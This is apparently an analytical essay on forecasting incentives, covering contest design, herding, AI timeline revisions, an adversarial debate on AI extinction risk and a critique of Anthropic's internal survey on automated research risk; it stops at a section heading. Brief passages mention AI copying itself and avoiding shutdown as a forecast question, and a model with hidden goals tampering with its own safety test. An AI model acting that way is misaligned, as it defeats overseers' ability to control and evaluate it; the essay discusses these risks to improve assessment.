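Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that people who care about both their score and beating a rival should typically exaggerate their forecasts towards 0% or 100%. This can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, so a reader can't easily tell whether the winner of a contest overrates their own knowledge or exaggerated only to win the prize.

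People do play contests this way. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. The Good Judgment Project also selected people by rank when it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. Their accuracy held up the following year, so luck and exaggeration can't explain most of their success.

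### Prizes by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can always make honesty the single best strategy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. Their remedy is to let the scores set the odds in a lottery. With two forecasters and one event,

chance of winning = ½ + ½ × (rival's Brier score − own Brier score).

The table applies both systems to a forecaster who believes 70% and faces an honest rival with the same belief.

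| Report | Expected Brier score | Chance if the best score wins | Chance in the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2100 | 50% | 50% |
| 71% | 0.2101 | 70% | Just under 50% |
| 90% | 0.2500 | 70% | 48% |
| 100% | 0.3000 | 70% | 45.5% |

In the lottery, anything that worsens a forecaster's expected score also lowers their chance of winning, so honesty is the best strategy again. The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses, since with 100 contestants nobody can have more than a 2% chance of winning.

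For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows, but this can take many questions. A forecaster with an average Brier score of 0.15 would win 52.5% of the lotteries against a rival with 0.20, and would take the prize about 69% of the time after 100 questions and 94% after 1,000.

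This version also requires the questions to be independent, and questions about AI seldom are. It also would not work with the log scores that Metaculus uses, because the lottery requires a score with a worst possible value. An organiser could avoid these problems by paying everyone according to their score, but one large prize attracts more publicity and is easier to administer.

### Herding and exaggeration

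Many public forecasters compete for a reputation instead of a prize. In David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein's 1990 model, two managers make decisions one after the other, and an audience judges how well informed they are. Well-informed managers tend to see similar evidence, so a disagreement suggests that at least one of them is badly informed. The second manager therefore copies the first, whatever their own evidence shows, and the audience learns only what the first manager knew.

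Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, explain why forecasters may lean towards the consensus even when they all publish at the same time. Suppose most people expect AI systems to score 40% on a hard test by December. A forecaster whose own analysis points to 60%, and who trusts it as much as the consensus, expects a score of 50%.

If the forecaster publishes 50%, readers who know the consensus can work out that the private analysis pointed to 60%, and a result near 50% would make that analysis look ten points wrong. If the forecaster publishes 45%, readers infer that the analysis pointed to 50%, which is where the forecaster expects the result to fall. The forecaster therefore looks better informed by publishing 45%, which is closer to the consensus.

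Readers may realize that forecasters shade their numbers to look well informed. In the model, readers who expect this can trust only the direction of a forecast, such as "higher than the consensus", and not its size. Forecasters who care too much about looking well informed therefore give their readers less information.

A prize for the closest forecast has the opposite effect, because a forecaster who agrees with everyone else has to share the credit for being right. The forecaster in the example would do better to publish a number above 50%, where there are fewer rivals. When people want both a sound reputation and a prize, the two distortions can cancel out, but only if the incentives happen to balance exactly.

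Marinovic and colleagues tested whether competition or the wish to play safe had more influence on economists who forecast American growth for *Business Week* between 1972 and 2004. They estimated from 1,318 forecasts that an honest economist whose private evidence differed from the shared view by one percentage point should have moved their forecast away from that view by 0.13 points. The economists moved theirs by 0.27 points, about twice as far, which suggests that competition had the stronger influence.

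Overconfidence could produce the same result, as could economists starting from different views of the economy. But other studies have also found exaggeration. In *Housing Starts in Canada, Japan, and the United States*, Pierdzioch, Rülke and Stadtmann found that housing forecasters scattered their predictions around the consensus, and that forecasts in Canada and the United States were less accurate when they scattered them more. *Do US Macroeconomic Forecasters Exaggerate their Differences* (2015) reports that forecasters of growth and inflation tend to exaggerate their differences at most horizons but herd at the shortest one, when the deadline is closest.

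Exaggeration can help someone who averages many forecasts. Honest forecasts all contain the same public information, so a simple average gives that information too much weight, and exaggeration partly corrects this. But an organiser can make the same correction to honest forecasts mathematically, without guessing how much each person exaggerated.

### Platform scores and bets

A platform such as Metaculus lets people change their forecasts as evidence arrives. Suppose a forecaster says 20%, then learns something halfway through the year that makes them believe 60%. If the platform averages daily Brier scores, where lower is better, keeping the old number would raise their expected score for each remaining day by (0.20 − 0.60)² = 0.16. Revising also isn't embarrassing if few people look at the old number.

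Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* that repeated scoring pressures the losing side of a debate to reconsider. Outside a tournament, people whose predictions fail can claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Members of the Good Judgment Project were about as free of overconfidence as weather forecasters, and Tetlock and colleagues think the threat to members' reputations may be one reason. But many members also received training, so scoring may not fully explain the result. A leaderboard can undo some of the benefit by making forecasters care about rank again.

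Bets are a cruder test of forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel records a disagreement between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%.

At those odds, Kokotajlo could pay Erdil $35 for a ticket that pays $100 if the explosion happens. If Kokotajlo's figure is taken as exactly 50%, each would expect to gain $15. But the bet would show only that one of them puts the probability above 35% and the other below it. Kokotajlo could lower his estimate to 40% and still want the same side of the bet, so he would have no financial reason to mention the change.

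The result would also be weak evidence for either forecast. An explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.5 to 1, and no explosion by then would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Erdil's shorter-term predictions should be more informative. He expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

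People who bet publicly can easily become defensive about their forecasts, because they have chosen a side in front of an audience. Tetlock and colleagues propose a version in which opponents agree, before the evidence arrives, how it should change their confidence. This should do more to encourage revision, because someone who then changes their mind is keeping to the agreement rather than abandoning their side.

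### Grading one's own scenario

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes how AI might automate programming and then reach superintelligence during 2027. Their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, later estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 was roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

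Some individual predictions missed by much more. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached 74.5%, an increase about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than the scenario predicted.

Graders have a lot of freedom in how they combine such results. The 65% figure averages across categories, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors preferred the lowest figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought was less informative about AI's abilities. They also admitted an error in a graph of the length of programming tasks that AI could complete. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the original graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind it.

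Qualitative predictions leave even more room for interpretation. The forecasters defended a prediction that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader objected that they had never defined the word. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the forecasters explained that a very low grade for how much AI speeds up research came mostly from a lower estimate of the starting point. The forecaster had been unsure how best to handle this in the calculations.

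A scenario also describes a single path without attaching probabilities to its events, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Measuring its "pace" treats a missed date as a delay, which resembles the defence that an event will happen eventually. But the authors have changed their forecasts as well as explained them. By the end of 2025 they had come to expect slower progress, and in 2026 they revised their forecasts towards faster progress.

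In April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI that a company would lay off all its software engineers to keep. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, listed the reasons, including newly tested models and faster growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly earlier dates but described "huge weaknesses" in their previous method and added new methods.

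On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. This implied that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues linked to Kokotajlo's August forecast, which had given a 50% chance before 2029, and asked readers to correct any mistakes.

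These changes are much more like revising a forecast than defending one. The move away from 2027 is the stronger sign of openness, because people who published a scenario called *AI 2027* have an obvious reason to welcome evidence for that date.

Having outsiders grade forecasts can reduce the conflict of interest in self-grading. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known essay, which predicted in 2024 that AI would match humans at most intellectual work by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as still open or too early to grade, and it states in advance what evidence would change each verdict. Surveys also show whether a miss was unusual. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that the AI Futures Project helped to study. Like *AI 2027*, the survey's respondents overestimated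 the SWE-bench result, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%.

### Announced changes of mind

On 13 November 2026, three days after the AI Futures Project's update, Patel announced a similar change of view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His reasons included METR's findings at Anthropic and AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

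Patel stated his old view next to his new one, so readers could see how far he had moved and why. But he did not put a probability on the 2030 date, which will make it hard to score. He had earlier given a 60% chance of human-level general AI by 2040, according to the show notes of the Limitless Podcast. That forecast is easier to score, though slow to resolve.

The agreement between Patel and the AI Futures Project is also weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasts would be. Both relied on METR's findings, and Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay. They may have been right to respond to the same evidence, but outsiders can't distinguish that from herding.

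An announced change of mind can also become a new position to defend. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) called many of the critics' points interesting and compelling. One critic, Cindy Wu, had argued that most of the work in building general AI lies in turning vague goals into measures that AI can improve on without cheating, and in finding the data to do it. Patel agreed that data mattered and cited a study he had helped fund, which found that better data explained more of the progress in the early stage of training than better model designs did. But he argued that machine learning researchers had made most of those improvements, so AI could make them too.

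This could be a good answer to Wu or defensive bolstering. Readers could tell more easily if Patel had named, before publishing, some evidence that would push the date back.

### A dispute over a summary

Forecasters are also held accountable for forecasts that other people summarise. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among members of the public. In a blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on the progress of automated forecasting.

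Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the word "bullish". Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a passage from the institute's full report that the blog post left out, in which forecasters warned that the test compares AI with a fixed human result from 2024, includes many questions on which access to data is an advantage, and gives AI systems repeated attempts. If 20 independent systems each have a 5% chance of beating the human result by luck in one evaluation, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

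The blog post told readers that forecasters debated the significance of the milestone, but it left out their reasons. A superforecaster could expect AI to pass the test early and still think that passing it would mean little, so "bullish" was accurate about the date but misleading about what the forecasters thought AI would be able to do.

Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer, also chose a flattering comparison. It described superforecasters as "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on one set of questions, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59, where lower is better. The AI's score was 48% higher, but the same gap could be described as the superforecasters scoring 32% lower. Both organisations had reasons to defend their wording, and the full report served readers better, since it gave the forecasters' reasoning along with the dates.

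Newspapers caused a similar problem for the AI Futures Project. Several compared the year that *AI 2027* had presented as most likely with a median from a newer model. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely single year but give only a 50% chance that the event will happen by 2030, which makes 2030 their median. Comparing the two would show a three-year "delay" even if the forecaster had not changed their mind. The project's forecasters corrected the newspapers in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, but conceded that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

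### Anonymity, dated logs and longer records

Anonymous forecasters don't have to worry about how a bold or dull number will look, but they also get no credit for being right and avoid embarrassment when they are wrong. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters compromises by publishing forecasts under code numbers, so readers can follow each forecaster's record without knowing whose it is. Forecasters generally keep their places in the survey if their long-run accuracy is good enough.

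The evidence that anonymity makes forecasts more honest is weak. If public competition causes exaggeration, anonymous forecasts should be closer together, but Marinovic and colleagues found them more spread out than those in a comparable public survey. Forecasters often seem to send the anonymous survey the numbers they have already prepared for publication, which complicates the comparison. Anonymity can still persuade experts to take part. Tetlock had to promise it to the 284 experts in his early research on political forecasts because they were wary of having their accuracy measured.

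A dated log of revisions would suit well-known AI forecasters better, since their readers want to know who is making the forecast. Each entry should give the old probability, the new one and the evidence that caused the change. Such a log would have prevented the newspapers' confusion, and it would let readers check for slow updating. Forecasters who can already tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. The AI Futures Project's updates in April, August and November 2026 all moved towards earlier dates. This is only weak evidence that its forecasters were reacting too slowly, because three revisions would all go the same way a quarter of the time if each direction were equally likely.

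A log could also discourage forecasters from revising their forecasts if readers treat every change as an admission of failure. Scoring each day's forecast helps, because anyone who keeps an outdated number to look consistent gets a worse accuracy score.

Longer scoring periods make exaggeration less rewarding. In the contest between two people who believe 70%, the one who reports 90% wins only if more than 80% of the events happen. The exaggerator's chance of winning is 70% on one question, about 27% on ten independent questions, and about 1% on 100.

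The temptation to exaggerate lasts longer in a large contest. If 999 honest forecasters with the same beliefs tie after 100 questions, each has a 0.1% chance of winning the prize by lot, while a lone exaggerator has a 0.9% chance of beating them all. The problem returns even in a small contest when the questions are about AI, because someone who exaggerates the pace of progress will be too high or too low on most of them at once. 100 questions may therefore offer little more protection than ten. Mixing in unrelated questions would also help, especially if organisers reported a separate score for each topic.

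## Do debates between opponents improve AI risk forecasts?

In 2022 and 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute twice asked people who disagreed about AI risk to debate it at length. Hardly anyone changed their forecast because of the other side's arguments. Nobody knows yet whether the debates made anyone more accurate, because the main question was what AI will have done by 2100.

The first debate was part of the institute's tournament on threats to humanity, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast alone and then in teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. An expert who feared AI therefore had to explain why to superforecasters who thought the danger was remote, and had a reason to take their objections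 seriously.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's forecasts. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to face embarrassing feedback. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were. The difference between their long-run and short-run forecasts could also reflect what they sincerely believed, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s has no reason to make alarming forecasts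 for 2024.

### Eight weeks with an opponent

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the case for AI risk had not received a fair hearing, because participants had many other questions to answer and few of the experts knew the arguments well. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a smaller debate that the institute ran in April and May 2023, partly to test this criticism. The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which scientists with clashing theories design studies of their competing predictions (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*).

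The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the tournament had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject, partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

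Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with an opponent. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. Moderators steered most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

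| Forecast | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Average of the sceptics | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Average of the concerned | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned forecasters' median forecast fell from 250 to 167 times the sceptics' median. But the ratio between the two groups' averages hardly changed, from about 53 to 52, because the sceptics' average fell too.

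Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared, which could have come from the debate.

### Which events would change their minds?

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas for questions whose answers could shift people's views by 2030. For each of the most promising questions, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and what risk of catastrophe they would forecast if it happened. The table shows the medians for five of these questions. Alignment means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

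| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned) | Risk if it happens (concerned) | Chance (sceptics) | Risk if it happens (sceptics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
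| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

The question about evaluators such as METR was the most promising for reducing disagreement, but it would not reduce it by much. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, whom they call Blake and Yael. If evaluators find these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap between them would widen from 22.7 points to 30.3. If evaluators don't find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to 19.2. Combining the pair's own forecasts gives the discovery a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

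0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

On average, the answer would narrow the gap by about one point. Blake and Yael would move closer together only if the warning sign did not appear.

The sceptics may have been open-minded even though they expected their forecasts to change little. Someone who believes the risk is 0.1% would contradict themselves if they saw more than a 10% chance of finding evidence that would raise their forecast to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

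For each group, the most informative question due to be settled by 2030 was whether people the group already trusted would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant would lower their forecast to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly take such a change as a sign that new evidence had appeared, though they might also be deferring to their peers.

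People may not respond to events as they predict. Concerned participants forecast the risk if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median forecast was 37% when they had ten minutes to think. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their initial forecast of the risk. They also often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet a few lowered theirs substantially during the project because policymakers were paying more attention.

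### Were they defending a position?

Tetlock's social contingency model predicts that opponents like these will barely change their forecasts. They knew each other's views, but they also had positions to defend, like the students in the 1989 experiment who took a stand first. The sceptics had already submitted forecasts on AI extinction, and the organisers chose the concerned participants for views they were thought to hold. The forecasters also had ten allies on the same forum, whose approval may have mattered more to them than that of their opponents.

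However, neither debate included a comparison group that studied the same arguments without an audience, so they can't show that defensive bolstering kept the two sides from agreeing. Some results count against that explanation. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as its opponents did, and several concerned participants became less worried when policymakers took an interest, which people determined to defend a high forecast could easily have dismissed.

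A shortage of new evidence explains this pattern better. Participants mostly exchanged arguments, which told them little about what AI will be like decades from now. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who moves from 0.12% to 20% needs evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. A concerned participant needs equally strong evidence to move from 20% to 0.12%. A few video calls probably didn't provide evidence that strong in either direction.

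An opponent's disagreement can be evidence only to someone who trusts the opponent's judgment. Neither the experts nor the superforecasters trusted the other group's reasoning enough to change their forecasts much. A track record would not have settled whom to trust, since Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

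Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining disagreement to four expectations about AI:

- how soon it will far surpass humans
- how likely it is to develop goals that lead to human extinction
- how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone
- how well society will respond to the danger.

They also found differences in worldview that went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments without real-world examples. Concerned participants were more willing to rely on theory and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

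The two sides could apply the same logic and reach opposite conclusions. A sceptic might reason that extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, which makes the risk about 3% if they are independent. A concerned participant might reason that survival requires five things to go right, each with a 50% chance, which makes the risk about 97%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so they would have to argue about whether safety or disaster is the normal outcome when a much more capable AI arrives.

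Differences in values seem less important. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, also concludes that people disagree mainly about causes and predictions rather than morals.

All of these explanations could be partly right. An experiment could separate them by giving the same arguments to people who have never forecast AI risk. Half would make a forecast before reading the arguments and half afterwards, and some in each half would expect to meet an opponent whose views they knew. If only those who made a forecast first resisted the arguments, commitment would be the likely cause. If people's trust in theoretical arguments predicted their forecasts whatever the order, worldview would be a better explanation.

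### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A team whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. In *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who actually disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters led groups to produce more and better solutions. Sincere dissenters were more effective even than devil's advocates who held the view they had been told to argue.

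In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth, Connell and colleagues (2001) found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held, which resembles defensive bolstering. Listeners who know that someone is playing a part may treat the objections as an exercise, and then feel surer of their original view because they have heard the other side. Colleagues have more reason to work out why a sincere dissenter disagrees, because that person will still disagree when the meeting ends.

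These experiments examined people's thoughts and solutions, not the accuracy of their probabilities. A devil's advocate might still find a forecasting error that nobody else had looked for. The institute's debate had sincere dissenters on both sides and produced little agreement. That does not contradict Nemeth's results, because a dissenter can improve other people's thinking without persuading them.

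The results suggest that a team of risk assessors who all put a danger at 2% would do better to find a colleague who already puts it at 15% than to ask one of the team to pretend to disagree. The colleague could write down the estimate and the reasons for it before hearing the team's number. However, managers cannot order someone to disagree sincerely, and a dissenter who expects to be punished for speaking up may keep quiet.

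### What debate can achieve without agreement

Debate can show people that their disagreement is narrower than they thought. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave these a 35% chance by 2100, less than five times the median sceptic's 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%.

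Much of the dispute was therefore about timing and about extinction in particular. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* shared the concerned group's general outlook but found the focus on extinction confusing, because they thought it perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes.

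Opponents may also agree about what to do, which a minister who read only their probabilities would miss. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Scientists who try adversarial collaboration report similarly mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed some of them. About 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Scholars who agree to work with an opponent may be unusually open-minded, so other people might change their minds less often.

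This kind of debate takes a lot of time. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours on the project in total. *Why They Disagree* used an automated method to extract the main arguments from public conversations, which should take people much less time. But the method can't show which evidence would change a particular person's forecast, or by how much.

People who rely on the forecasts can average the two sides' probabilities themselves and still see each side's reasons, so they don't need the two sides to compromise. Suppose a reader thinks the right probability is either 0.12% or 20% but has no idea which. Choosing one at random adds about 0.020 on average to the expected Brier score, while using the midpoint adds 0.010.

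Debate can also help opponents set up bets in which they agree beforehand how the evidence should change their confidence. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) suggest using scorecards to encourage rival schools to honour such bets. The participants in the 2023 debate have already recorded much of what they would need for such a bet. If evaluators find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown, anyone can check whether the sceptics raise their forecasts as far as they said they would.

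## How reliable are AI companies' internal risk judgments?

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not replace a junior researcher at the company. AI that can do research might speed up its own development faster than anyone can check that it is safe. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". METR, an outside evaluation group, agreed with the rating but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't support it. The company's assessors were probably right, but they might not have detected a mistake using their method.

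### Who knows what the boss thinks?

Anthropic's policy at the time set a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To apply such thresholds, Anthropic says, specialist teams tested several versions of the model during training, kept the highest score any version achieved, and wrote a report. A separate group of staff, the Alignment Stress Testing team, criticised the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, then made the decision. To assess automated research, Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its technical staff.

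| Step | Who judges | What they could know about their audience's views |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Specialist teams | The company's published verdict on the previous model |
| Staff opinion | 16 technical staff | What the company expected, from the wording of the survey |
| Internal review | Alignment Stress Testing team | The conclusion their colleagues had drafted |
| Sign-off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The findings and the criticisms |

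Almost everyone could guess what the next person in the chain expected to hear, but some of those people may have expected to hear doubts about the model's safety. Anthropic had warned in its verdict on the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, that it was becoming hard to rule out dangerous abilities with confidence, so an assessor who reported doubts was also repeating something the company had already said.

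The internal reviewers had the least reason to conform, because finding fault was their job. But they worked for the same executives as the people they criticised, and outsiders can judge their independence only if the company publishes their criticisms. Anthropic has sometimes published them. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a practice report on the risk from misaligned models with two reviews, one by Anthropic researchers and one by METR. The August 2026 risk report included a review by Claude itself, which, according to Mowshowitz, shared a worry that the company's measurements might mislead it.

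Later in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that staff can report suspected violations anonymously, that an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures, and that Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have ordinary security clearance. That wider readership could improve the assessors' reasoning, because a large group of colleagues with mixed opinions is closer to the audience in Tetlock's experiments, whose views were unknown, than a chief executive whose opinions everyone has read.

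Assessors can also be misled by their tools. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, working under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to fix the software that tested it and to analyse the results. A model with hidden goals could have tampered with its own test. Anthropic thought this unlikely because it had found no sign of such goals, but some of the evidence for their absence also came from tests.

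### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic turned to a survey because its automated tests could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the test's designer considered equivalent to an entry-level researcher's performance. On another task, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster using experimental scaffolding, the software and instructions that help a model carry out long tasks. A 300-fold improvement represented about 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model".

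Survey respondents judged whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Anthropic contacted all five people who had given the more alarming answers. It had reason to question some of them, because several had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey. For instance, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reported that it hardly sped up their own work. Anthropic concluded that the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or, on reflection, become more doubtful about the model's abilities. Anthropic wrote in its risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

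That sentence was wrong, because one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but that does not make their response a "no". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) suggested saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR called the miscount a significant problem in its original review, but left it out of the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

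METR had a more serious objection to the answer options. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people would have chosen it whether they had put the chance at 2% or 40%, and in both cases Anthropic could truthfully have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance of having such a model within three months would be a poor basis for calling the risk "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write any percentage.

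If staff had given percentages, Anthropic could also have checked their calibration, provided somebody had spent the three months trying to build the tools. METR doubted that the staff were well calibrated, because its own experiments had shown how badly people judge the effect of AI on their work. It was especially sceptical of guesses about what a model that people had barely used might do with better tools. Anthropic had deliberately included staff who were not heavy users, because heavy users' work might be unusually easy to automate. Staff estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

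The survey's wording also showed staff what Anthropic expected. Anthropic first told them that their answers would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate the model's abilities. Students in Tetlock's 1989 experiment shifted their opinions after learning only that a stranger was liberal or conservative, which is a weaker cue than a forecast from one's own employer.

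The sample was also small. If one in six of Anthropic's technical staff thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time.

### Checking only the alarming answers

METR considered the follow-up conversations a minor problem. People might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in what Anthropic told it about the conversations, but it had seen only summaries of them.

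Checking only one side's answers can distort a survey even if nobody applies any pressure. Suppose that six of 16 people believe a model meets a threshold and ten do not. Suppose also that a fifth of each group misread the question and tick the wrong box, and that a follow-up conversation always reveals what a person really believes. On average, 4.8 of the six believers and two of the other ten answer "yes", making 6.8 alarming answers.

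| Whom the company contacts | Average number of "yes" answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.8 |
| Only people who said "yes" | 4.8 |
| Only people who said "no" | 8.0 |
| Everybody | 6.0 |

Contacting only the people who said "yes" removes the two mistaken "yes" answers but misses the 1.2 believers who ticked "no" by mistake. The result is further from the truth than if the company had contacted nobody. Contacting all 16 people would have given the right answer and taken only 11 more messages.

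One-sided checking cannot explain Anthropic's whole result, however. If six people had believed that the model met the threshold, honest follow-ups would have left no "yes" answers only if all six had ticked the wrong box at first, a chance of about one in 16,000. The chance is one in 25 for two believers and one in five for one. One-sided checking could therefore easily have hidden one person's belief, but to hide the beliefs of five or six, the follow-up conversations would also have had to change people's minds or keep them from saying what they thought.

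Anthropic's explanation is a good reason to contact the other 11. If several of the five were thinking of the wrong threshold, the question was confusing, and some of the people who gave reassuring answers probably misread it too.

### The right answer from weak evidence

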